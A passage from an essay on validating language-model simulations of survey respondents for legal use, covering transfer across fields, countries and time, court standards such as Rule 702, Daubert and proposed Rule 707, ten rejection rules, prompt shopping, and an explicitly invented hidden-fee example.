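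| Independence or unification with China | 23% | 56% |

The question about independence used an eleven-point scale, which makes answers harder to predict exactly, but the random forest was tested on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on the most sensitive question in Taiwanese politics. If so, a legal simulation validated on contracts could fail in the same way on immigration or policing.

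Whether people agree with each other may matter as much as the topic. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys among others, and tested 45 models on them. Their score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers),

where distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If people divide 70 to 30 and a model predicts 90 to 10, it has the majority right but scores 0, because an even split would be just as close. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

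Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. This is a problem for legal simulations, because parties are more likely to litigate the cases that divide people. A researcher who validates a simulation on easy cases should therefore test it on hard cases in the same field, as well as on cases in other fields.

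It is less clear that accuracy falls steadily as the new task gets further from the old one. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They compared the correlations between questionnaires in the simulated data with those among 2,058 people. The two sets agreed at about 0.8 for moderately related questionnaires and about 0.6 for more distant ones. But the average error was no larger for the distant ones, and the human correlations for those questionnaires were bunched more closely around zero, which by itself makes high agreement harder to reach.

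### Other countries

Before testing whether a simulation transfers to another country, a researcher needs to know what people in the two countries have in common. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) repeated Tobia's earlier study with 2,351 people in ten countries. In each country, separate groups gave the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount for 33 everyday and legal questions. In nine countries, the median reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of them, for at least 85 percent of the questions. In India it did so for only 30 percent. If only amounts strictly between the two count, the share falls to 48.5 percent in Lithuania and zero in India but stays above half in the other eight countries.

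The amounts themselves differed considerably.

| Question | Country | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's notice (hours) | Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| | United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Loud events near homes (per year) | Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| | United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| | Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |

So a simulation could reproduce the pattern people share and still give the wrong number. If it estimated that a German landlord's average notice is 25 hours, reasonable notice is 30 and ideal notice is 35, it would show the usual pattern but set the reasonable notice 18 hours too short. Most models in Patel and colleagues' study produced an answer of 24 hours, which matches the American median here but is half the German one. A transfer test between countries should therefore check the pattern and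 the level separately.

The pattern also appeared in 85 percent of the questions among 53 Polish legal experts, compared with 97 percent among Polish lay people. This is some evidence that the pattern carries over between levels of legal training, though only about 18 experts answered each version of the questions.

Tobia and colleagues do not claim that the differences between countries reflect national attitudes. The Lithuanian participants had an average age of 20 and only a quarter were women, while the Dutch panel had an average age of 46. The Lithuanian translation of a question about extra costs on a $10,000 building contract appears to have asked about tens of thousands of dollars, and their median answer for a reasonable amount was $20,000. Indian participants gave a higher median for the "ideal" share of students who are bullied than for the "average" share, which suggests many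 of them misunderstood the task. A model that disagreed with the Indian answers might be closer to Indian opinion than the panel was.

A fair test between countries thus needs similar recruitment and carefully checked translations. Otherwise, a poor match may reflect flaws in the human benchmark rather than in the simulation. Existing benchmarks only partly help. SimBench covers people from more than 130 countries, but Hu and colleagues put every question to the models in English, so the benchmark can't show whether a simulation works equally well in another language.

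### Changes in norms and in models

A simulation can also become inaccurate over time, even within the same field and country, because people's views change. Surveys can be slow to catch up. In Arbel's example, the Federal Trade Commission's survey of how consumers understood "Made in USA" was about 25 years old when the agency reviewed its policy on those labels in 2020. Arbel suggests that a model could provide a cheap update. But a model learns from text written over many years, up to a cut-off date, so it's hard to know which year's consumers it represents. If a researcher checks it against an old survey, the two may agree because both are out of date.

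*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a way to test this, using yearly surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025. The researchers compare simulated answers with the real ones for each year. If a model follows change, its answers should shift with the real ones instead of staying much the same every year. If accuracy drops after the training cut-off, the model probably depended on information about the earlier years. The test includes GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ends in 2021, leaving several later surveys to predict. A legal version could ask a new human panel each year how long a 12-year-old may reasonably stay home alone.

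Models change faster than most norms do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out that newer versions aren't always better, yet most studies of synthetic respondents test only one version of each model. Some of the model names researchers use don't identify a version. Patel and colleagues list two Claude models with names ending in "latest", a label that a developer can later attach to a different version.

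Lee and Wang compared three successive releases of the open model Llama on 14 pairs of questionnaires. The two older releases each got the direction of the human correlation right for 13 pairs, and the newest for 10. The newest also had the largest average error. Lee and Wang recognize that a difference of three pairs is too small to show that the newest release is worse in general, but the result gives no reason to assume that an update preserves accuracy. They recommend checking every release.

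Such checks take little effort if the researcher keeps a set of unpublished vignettes with human answers and runs each new version of the model on them before using it. With a closed model, the researcher should hold back some vignettes each time to guard against leakage into the training data.

When a simulation stops matching people's judgments, either the people or the model may have changed. If the old version of the model is still available, researchers can compare each version with an old and a new human panel. If the old version matches the old panel but not the new one, and both panels were recruited in the same way, people's views have probably changed. If the panels agree with each other and only the new version doesn't match them, the update caused the mismatch. Researchers can store an open model's files, but they depend on the developer to keep the old version of a closed model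 running.

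## How courts test surveys and machine-generated evidence

A party that offers simulated answers in court must satisfy rules that predate language models. The closest comparison is the consumer survey. Sixty years ago it was unclear whether American courts would accept surveys, since a survey questions only part of a population and reports what people said outside court. Surveys are now common in trademark and false advertising cases, and several courts have held the lack of one against a plaintiff. The standard guide for federal judges is *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter in the manual on scientific evidence from the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies.

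### What courts ask of a human survey

A survey must question the people whose beliefs matter. In one case about software that police departments use to manage digital evidence, the survey should have covered potential buyers in law enforcement, but it covered people who used photographs in police work and had no influence on the purchase. Small mismatches reduce a survey's weight, but Diamond and colleagues advise judges to exclude a survey whose respondents do not substantially resemble the relevant population. Researchers screen respondents by asking questions such as which brands of orange juice they have bought lately. With a persona prompt, the researcher skips this step and assigns the model a qualifying identity, and nobody can check whether the model accurately represents how police software buyers think.

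In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which justifies a margin of error. If 20 percent of 400 randomly chosen dentists think Colgate makes a toothpaste called Goldgate, the figure for all dentists is probably between 16 and 24 percent. Most trademark surveys use paid online panels that are not random. The guide generally accepts these panels for comparing randomly assigned groups, but advises more caution in using them to measure exactly how many people hold a belief.

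A party could defend a silicon randomized trial in the same way, since it also compares randomly assigned groups. But the guide's argument assumes that the panel's members react to the difference between the versions as the wider population would. That assumption is reasonable for coffee drinkers who take online surveys, but it is disputed for a language model.

Questions must also be clear and neutral. When researchers asked people how many days a week they had butter, some wondered whether margarine counted, and the reported frequency dropped sharply once the question excluded it. In a dispute over a shampoo commercial, a survey asked how many brands each woman in the advertised test had tried. The correct answer was one, but four of the five possible answers were larger, and 95 percent of those who answered chose one of those four. Yes-or-no questions are also risky because people tend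 to agree, which has inflated results by about 10 percent across a number of studies.

Finally, respondents and interviewers should not know who is paying for the survey or why. This is hard to arrange with a model, which may recognize a lawsuit from the names of the two products.

### A trademark example

A control group shows how many people would have given the "confused" answer anyway. Suppose a coffee company claims that a rival's packaging looks too much like its own. An expert shows the rival's package to 200 coffee buyers and asks who makes the coffee. Another 200 see a control package without the disputed features. In the test group, 27 percent name the coffee company, and in the control group 10 percent do. Those 10 percent may be guessing, or naming the best-known brand, so the packaging accounts for

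27% − 10% = 17%.

With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for net confusion runs from about 10 to 24 percent. Courts have no fixed threshold, but they have sometimes treated a net figure of around 15 percent as support for the plaintiff and one below 10 percent as evidence for the defendant.

The table compares this survey with four invented simulations.

| Source of answers | Test group | Control group | Net confusion |
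|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey | 27% | 10% | 17% |
| Simulation A | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Simulation B | 27% | 0% | 27% |
| Simulation C | 35% | 18% | 17% |
| Simulation D | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Simulations A and B match the test group exactly, so an expert who checked only that group would trust both. But A would help the defendant, and B would make the plaintiff's case look much stronger than it is. B's error is plausible because a model that can identify the control product's maker would give that answer instead of guessing.

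Simulation C gets the net figure right because its errors for the two groups are equal and cancel out. The expert can't know this without human answers from both groups. Simulation D gives the most common answer in every session. Most people in both groups are not confused, so it finds no confusion. The models that kept answering "24 hours" to the landlord question had the same fault, but it is more serious here because confusion among a minority matters in trademark law.

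### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that it is likely to help the judge or jury, that it rests on enough facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony meets these requirements. Many courts had been leaving them to the jury, as questions about how much weight the testimony deserved.

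In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors a judge may consider in deciding whether a method is reliable: whether anyone has tested it, whether it has gone through peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts generally accept it. The list is flexible, so a method can fall short on one factor and still be admissible.

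Testing a simulation means comparing its answers with human answers to similar questions that the model has not seen. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert who validated a model on negligence vignettes and then used it on coffee packaging could face that objection.

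A favorable peer-reviewed article is evidence only for the models and prompts it tested. Results can vary considerably with the choice of model and settings, as Cummins showed by testing 252 combinations.

The error rate is the hardest factor to satisfy and the easiest to get wrong. If the expert in the coffee case ran 5,000 sessions with each package and got the same 27 and 10 percent, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 1.5 points, compared with 7 for the human survey. As with Arbel's repeated sessions, this margin measures only how much the results would vary if the same model were run again. Diamond and colleagues similarly note that weighting each of 40 respondents as one and a half people does not produce a sample of 60.

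A meaningful error rate has to come from testing the simulation on other cases. Suppose the expert has tried it on forty new packaging comparisons with human answers. After allowing for sampling error in the human surveys, its errors in net confusion average zero and have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 percent range around the simulated 17 percent runs from about 1 to 33 percent, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the human figure is below 10 percent. The forty comparisons should also be drawn at random from a defined set. Surveys from past lawsuits would be a poor substitute, because parties tend not to file surveys that hurt them and the ones they do file may be in the model's training data.

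A survey expert can cite professional codes and the reference guide itself as standards. Before running anything, an expert using a simulation could at least write down the model version, the prompt, the temperature, the number of sessions and the rule for discarding answers.

General acceptance overlaps with Rule 703, which lets experts rely on the kinds of data that others in their field reasonably rely on. Courts have admitted surveys without random samples partly because, as a judge wrote in a 1986 football trademark case, major companies used such studies "in making decisions of considerable consequence". Lawyers could make the same argument for synthetic panels once enough companies use them. I don't find that argument very persuasive, because a company that acts on a bad forecast sees the error in its sales, while a court gets no such feedback.

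### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when nobody testifies as an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. In a dispute about reasonableness, a lawyer might similarly file a motion with a printout of a thousand simulated answers attached.

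The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The draft required this evidence to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The comment period closed on February 16.

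Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Other supporters, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Some commenters objected that there was no problem to solve yet. In testimony for the first hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), one witness reported finding no case in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. This doesn't necessarily contradict the supporters, who are also concerned about older tools such as facial recognition. The witness's search also didn't cover cases in which an expert presents simulated answers, which is how they are more likely to reach a court.

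The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, supported the rule's aim but thought its wording would encourage unreliable evidence. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently. It noted that a Google Maps search is very different from a mercury thermometer reading, though the draft's notes listed the thermometer as a simple instrument.

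The committee met on May 7, 2026 and rewrote the rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the new draft, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence":

- The party offering the output must prove the same things that Rule 702 requires of expert testimony.
- It must ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A court may accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances".
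- It must give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule exempts facts that a court may accept without proof.
- Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set.

A simulated panel that predicts what consumers think clearly fits that definition. The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment and planned instead to hear from technology experts at its fall meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) dates to October 15. LCJ, a coalition of corporate and defense lawyers, reported in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the agenda included whether the rule was needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as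 "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it would first have to publish the new version for another round of comments.

The explanatory note to the new draft lists questions that a judge could already ask about a simulation under Rule 702. One is whether the training data represents the population in the case. Another is whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, which amounts to asking for a transfer test. Others are whether the output can be reproduced, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. A closed model that its developer has since changed or withdrawn would do badly on several of these questions.

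The note also covers systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, which describes large language models fairly well. Under the note, courts should usually reject such a system's output, but an expert can overcome this objection by explaining how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes errors. The case for admitting a simulated panel's output would therefore depend almost entirely on how its answers compare with those of real people.

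Bellin prefers to treat the problem as one of hearsay, the rule against relying on statements made outside court. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Surveys faced a hearsay objection too, which Rule 703 settled by shifting the focus to the quality of the method. But a court could in principle question survey respondents under oath, which it can't do with simulated ones.

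### Synthetic surveys before a human one

Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) propose a more modest use in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, written for the Brattle Group, a consultancy that sells such work. They would use simulated answers to decide whether a survey is worth running and how to design it, then survey real people. An expert could compare wordings, look for questions that seem to lead respondents, or explore how a small and scattered group of buyers might differ. With so few buyers available, a simulated trial run would save them for the actual survey.

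This is the "simulate then validate" strategy described earlier, and its advantage is that the court sees only human answers. The evidence for it is weaker than the article suggests, because Weemaes and colleagues rely on simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews. An expert who hasn't yet recruited anyone has no interviews and must use demographic personas, which did much worse in Park and colleagues' study. Weemaes and colleagues do warn that models may copy or amplify errors in human surveys, such as people's habit of overstating their virtues, and they are studying this.

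Simulated pretests could also make surveys less neutral. A human pretest usually involves 25 to 75 people, so cost limits how many versions an expert can try. With a model, a plaintiff's expert could test two hundred wordings in an afternoon and choose the one that produces the most confusion. The survey would still question real people, but the expert would have picked its wording to get a favorable answer. Diamond and colleagues point out that federal procedure may require experts to disclose pilot work that their opinions rely on. The same reasoning should apply to simulated pilots, and a judge could ask for every wording the expert tried.

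### A court-appointed expert

Disclosure only partly solves this problem, because the rules protect most conversations between lawyers and their experts. The opposing party may never learn who suggested a prompt or why. It has even less control when a judge privately consults a model about the meaning of words, as Judge Newsom did.

Arbel suggests using Rule 706, under which a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert. The expert must report the findings to both sides, and either side can depose and cross-examine the expert. The parties could then challenge the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. They can still call their own experts.

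In the coffee case, each company could propose its own prompts and control package before anyone sees a result, and the expert could run them all. If net confusion were 17 percent with the plaintiff's wording and 5 percent with the defendant's, the judge would learn that the model's results could not settle the matter. If one party had run the tests alone, it could have shown the court only the figure that helped its case.

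The procedure helps less when the two sides' prompts give the same answer, because both could share an error that only human respondents would reveal. An appointed expert would still need to show that the method is reliable. To address this, the judge could have the expert put the same question to a small human panel, at the parties' expense. That would reduce the savings that make simulation attractive. Judges have also rarely appointed experts under Rule 706, even for evidence they already understood.

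## When a simulation should be rejected

Researchers have not agreed on how accurate a simulation must be before anyone relies on it. Hullman and colleagues find "little consensus" even on what it means to show that simulated answers are valid. In published work, researchers differ mainly in which failures they tolerate.

Purushothama and colleagues set the strictest standard. For questions about the ordinary meaning of words, they would reject a model if its answers are unstable when the question is rephrased or if they don't track the judgments of lay readers. A model that meets both conditions may still have other faults that rule it out. Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulation for exploring ideas, such as choosing which experiment to run next, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Arbel is the most permissive and would rely on the direction of simulated effects but not on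 their precise size.

Suppose a model always ranks two loan notices in the same order as people do, but reports a difference between them three times as large. Arbel would let a regulator use the model's ranking to choose a notice, while Hullman and colleagues would want people to judge the chosen notice first.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites a reporting checklist for language models in behavioral science. Good reporting helps others check a simulation, but someone still has to decide which results are bad enough to reject it.

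### Ten rules in order

The rules below draw on all three positions. The first two don't require running the model. The third requires running it but doesn't require human answers, which the next five do. The last two are for checking whether the earlier results still apply to the case at hand.

1. Reject the simulation if the legal question is normative, such as whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under what Arbel calls a hybrid standard, such as negligence, it can inform only the descriptive part.
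2. Reject it if the researcher cannot exclude training leakage, unless the test vignettes are a random draw from a defined set. Accuracy on remembered cases says little about new ones.
3. Reject it if harmless rewording flips the answer, because whoever chooses the wording then chooses the result.
4. Reject it if the model finds effects where people show none. A simulated effect is then no evidence that the fact matters to anyone.
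5. Reject it if the direction is wrong. A lawyer who trusted it would stress the very fact that hurts the client.
6. Reject it if the size or level misses by more than the margin set for the dispute. A false advertising claim can turn on whether 10 or 25 percent of buyers were misled.
7. Reject it if the spread collapses where disagreement matters. A judge who sees near-unanimous simulated answers may take a contested question away from the jury.
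8. Reject it if the error is concentrated in one group. An error of 20 points among a fifth of consumers adds only 4 points to the overall error, and the law may exist to protect that fifth.
9. Reject it if nobody has tested it in this field of law. Hullman and colleagues report that in one large set of repeated experiments, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent on sensitive topics such as race and gender.
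10. Reject it if the model version has changed since the tests. Cummins found no general advantage for newer models, so nobody should assume that an update has improved the match with people.

### The test with no true effect

To apply the fourth rule, the researcher changes a fact that should not matter, such as the color of the car in a dispute over a loan. Any shift in the simulated answers is a false alarm, but the researcher should count only shifts above a set size, say five percentage points, rather than every statistically significant one.

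If a researcher tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of irrelevant changes and tests twenty changes, it is sensible to reject the simulation at four false alarms. A model with a 5 percent false alarm rate would raise four or more only 1.6 percent of the time. A model that reacts to 40 percent of irrelevant changes would be rejected 98 percent of the time, but one that reacts to 20 percent would still pass about two times in five. Twenty changes therefore reliably catch only models with high false alarm rates. Five changes are far too few, because a model that raised no false alarms in five tests could still have a rate as high as 45 percent.

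False alarms do the most damage when few of the tested facts would influence people, which Hullman and colleagues think is normal in exploratory research. Suppose a lawyer uses a model to test 100 facts, ten of which would influence people, and the model flags eight of the ten. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it also flags four or five of the other 90, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged facts would influence people. At 40 percent, it flags 36 of the other 90, and the share falls to less than one in five.

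Some changes that look irrelevant do matter. Buyers might trust one dealership's name more than another's, for instance, and a model that reacted to the name would then be right. A human panel can settle whether a change matters, but it needs many people. If about 40 percent of people give a certain answer, it takes roughly 1,650 people per version to show that a change moves this figure by less than five points. Testing only the changes that affected the model's answers requires fewer people. If the model shifted by ten points, about 400 people per version are usually enough to show that people did not shift that much.

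A model that ignores every change will never react to one that people would ignore, so the researcher must include some changes that do affect people's judgments. Those changes also test whether the model's judgments shift in the same direction as people's.

### Why the rules must come before the results

A researcher who has already seen the results can choose a margin that the simulation meets, or choose settings that bring the simulation within the margin. Cummins shows how widely results can vary with the choice of model and settings. In one of the two studies, 85 people had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one comparing gut feelings about black and white Americans. Their scores had a correlation of 0.26. Across the 252 combinations of model and settings that Cummins tried, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest was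 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With everything else unchanged, a temperature of 1.5 gave −0.18 and a temperature of 0.5 gave zero.

With that many combinations, some will fit by luck. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves and compared how well the second half and each simulation predicted the correlation in the first. In 99.7 percent of the splits, at least one simulation predicted it better than the second half did, although on average only 45 percent of the simulations were better.

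Cummins also tried holding out half of the people. With the chosen settings, the simulated correlation differed from the human one by 0.003 in the half used to choose them and by 0.381 in the other. About half of that gap arose because the human correlation itself rose from 0.165 in one half to 0.357 in the other. In the other study, which used 500 people, the match between human and simulated patterns fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. So holding out part of the data works, but it needs a larger panel than the first study had.

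*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses the term in its title for wrong scientific conclusions caused by a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. The paper measures the risk as the chance of a false conclusion when someone picks at random among reasonable configurations, so the risk exists even without bad faith. It studies models that label texts, but researchers who simulate people face the same choices.

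A litigant has a reason to try many prompts and report only the most favorable result, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". One of Arbel's examples is a juice labeled "made from natural fruit" that contains artificial flavors. Suppose the label would mislead 30 percent of shoppers, and estimates from reasonable prompts scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 points. A plaintiff who tries fifty independent prompts and reports the highest estimate will get about 48 percent on average. The producer can report the lowest of fifty and get about 12 percent. Each side's expert could defend every setting under oath, but the reported estimate would still be misleading because nobody else sees the other 49 results.

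### Registration, disclosure and a rerun

Cummins recommends that researchers state in advance, ideally in a registered plan, what the simulation is for, which human benchmark they will use, and how they will measure success. They should also list the plausible combinations of settings and report the results for each. In the juice case, a court would then see fifty estimates ranging from about 12 to 48 percent.

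Researchers have begun to register this kind of work. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reports a preregistered validation, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses the practice for agents. But registration is weaker protection here than in research on people, because a human survey takes time and leaves invoices, while a simulation can take minutes. A party can run fifty prompts in private and then register the one that gave the most favorable result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points to a remedy, which is to register the study before the model it will use exists, so that nobody can try out prompts on it first. Waiting for a new model is more practical in academic research than in a lawsuit with a trial date. The remedy is also incomplete, because a prompt that misleads one model may well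 mislead its successor.

Courts therefore need disclosure as well. Arbel proposes that a court relying on simulated answers disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, so that the parties can respond with their own. A party that offers such answers should disclose at least as much, plus every run it abandoned and every reply it discarded. In Cummins's second study, 13 of 66 combinations produced too little usable output for the full analysis, because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Leaving those combinations out without saying so would make the method look more dependable than it is.

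The other side should then rerun the simulation with twenty prompts drawn at random from a list to which both sides have contributed. Repeating the original prompt would show only that the expert reported the result honestly. In the juice example, the average of the twenty estimates would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so the plaintiff's 48 percent would clearly be an outlier. However, the rerun will repeat any error that all the prompts share.

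### How strict to be

A lawyer who asks a model how customers might misread a draft contract hardly needs the rules for rejecting a simulation, because the lawyer can judge each suggestion and a bad one takes only a minute to read. But the lawyer can't treat a short list of misreadings as proof that the contract is clear.

An agency that uses a simulation to choose which fee notices to test in a public survey should apply the rules on rewording, false alarms and direction. If a notice is meant to protect older borrowers, the agency should also apply the rule on groups. It can tolerate errors of size, because the survey will measure the size.

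The agency should be stricter if the simulation can end the inquiry. Arbel suggests that regulators use simulated answers to decide whether they need a full study. If the model wrongly predicts that consumers will understand a notice, the agency never collects the answers that would reveal the mistake. It could guard against this by surveying people about a random tenth of the notices that pass the simulation. Hullman and colleagues similarly suggest that laboratories publish their simulated screening alongside the final human results, so that everyone can learn how far to trust a model's ranking.

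A simulation used as evidence at trial should satisfy all ten rules, because any error would hurt the opponent, who had no say in the method. A party that wants to prove how many people were misled also needs human answers and a statistical correction.

### When the alternative is a judge's intuition

When a court rejects a simulation, it is often left with the judge's own impression, which nobody tests. In *Becerra v. Dr Pepper* (2019), an appeals court ruled that the plaintiff had not plausibly shown that reasonable consumers read "diet" in a soft drink's name as a promise of weight loss. The same year, in *Koehn v. Delta Outsource Group*, another appeals court conceded that federal judges are not necessarily good proxies for the "unsophisticated consumers" whom debt-collection law protects. Arbel argues that a simulation should be compared with what courts would realistically do without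 it.

Excluding a simulation can cause more mistakes than admitting it, or fewer. Suppose judges misread lay opinion in 30 of 100 cases and a simulation does so in 20. Excluding the simulation then causes ten extra mistakes. But if parties can try many prompts and submit only the answer they like best, and this raises the simulation's mistakes to 35, admitting it causes five extra mistakes. There is little evidence on the real error rates for reasonableness. The closest is Martínez's study of ordinary meaning, where the model matched lay consensus about as often as courts did.

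Judges err in different directions, and appeals expose their disagreements. If courts all consulted one model, they would tend to make the same mistake, and expressing the model's answer as a percentage would make that mistake look like a measurement.

A survey is also an alternative to simulation and intuition. Patel and colleagues paid their participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes, so getting 500 people to answer 25 questions would cost about $700 before the platform's fees. A survey that will survive cross-examination costs far more, mostly because of the expert's fees. But a party that can pay an expert to run a simulation can usually also afford a few hundred participants, so it loses little if the court wrongly rejects the simulation. The loss is greater for someone like the tenant in another of Arbel's examples, who can't afford an expert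 and wants to know whether damage to an apartment counts as normal wear and tear.

A judge deciding alone could give split simulated answers more weight than unanimous ones. Models usually understate disagreement, so if the answers stay split when the question is reworded, the judge has good reason to doubt that all reasonable people would agree. Unanimous answers may reflect that same tendency, so they are a poor reason to dismiss a claim.

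### A hidden-fee case

Every figure in this example is invented. A lender's flyer advertises "No Fee Financing" for cars, but its contract adds $2.99 to each payment, much as in the vignette by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers. Buyers sue for false advertising. Their expert simulates 1,000 buyers who see the flyer and 1,000 who see it without the words "No Fee". In the first group, 50 percent expect to pay no fees, compared with 14 percent in the second, a net effect of 36 points. The plaintiffs argue that any net effect above 15 points proves their case.

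The expert tested the simulation on forty other loan advertisements, drawn at random from a defined set, each with and without a promise of no fees. A thousand recent car buyers judged four advertisements each, which gave 50 human answers for each version of each advertisement. Separate tests covered rewording, false alarms and direction. The expert registered all the limits before running any of the tests.

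| Rule | Limit | Result (invented) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normative question | The court is asking what buyers understand | It is | Pass |
| 2. Leakage | All test material is unpublished and newer than the model's training data | It is | Pass |
| 3. Rewording | None of ten wordings takes the net effect below 15 points | 31 to 39 points | Pass |
| 4. No true effect | Fewer than 4 false alarms in 20 | 2 | Pass |
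| 5. Direction | Right on at least 9 of 10 changes that move people | 9 | Pass |
| 6. Size | Average error in the net effect is under 5 points | 9 points too high (90% interval 6 to 12) | Fail |
| 7. Spread | Near-unanimous on at most 3 of the 30 advertisements that divide people | 2 | Pass |
| 8. Groups | No age group's error exceeds 10 points | 24 points for buyers over 65 | Fail |
| 9. Field | Tested on consumer credit | It was | Pass |
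| 10. Version | Same version as in the tests | The developer has updated it | Fail |

The simulation passes several of the rules only because of the facts of this case. It passes the first because the plaintiffs use it to show what buyers expected. If they had offered it to prove that the fee was unfair, the court should have rejected it without considering the other rules. It would have failed the second rule if the expert had tested it on Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's vignette, which has been in print for years. If the dispute had been about a surgeon's duty to warn patients, tests on loan advertisements would not have satisfied the ninth rule. Predicting nine of ten directions correctly is good evidence, since a model that guessed would do that well only 1 percent of the time.

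The simulation fails on effect size mainly because it overestimates how many people expect no fees when an advertisement includes the promise. Across the forty advertisements, 38 percent of people expected no fees with the promise and 14 percent without it, a difference of 24 points. The simulation gave 46 and 13 percent, a difference of 33 points.

Most of that excess comes from buyers over 65, who make up a fifth of the panel. In that group, the promise misled 40 percent of real people but 64 percent of simulated buyers. Among younger buyers, the error was only 4 points. The personas seem to exaggerate the stereotype that older people are gullible. If the plaintiffs were all retired, the simulation would badly overstate their case.

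The court should reject this simulation as proof of how many buyers were misled. The expert could try to repair it by rerunning the tests on the new version. If the errors are the same, subtracting the average excess would reduce the net effect from 36 to 27 points. But the error also varied between advertisements, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the 95 percent range for this flyer would be about 15 to 39 points.

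A survey of 400 car buyers about the flyer would have a margin of error of about 8 points, and nobody would need to argue about the model. The expert used 1,000 people to validate a simulation that provides less evidence about this flyer than that survey would have. Validating a simulation would make more sense for an agency that reviews two hundred such flyers a year and must decide which to investigate. The simulation is good enough for that purpose once the agency has tested the new version, provided the agency asks real people over 65 about any flyer aimed at them.
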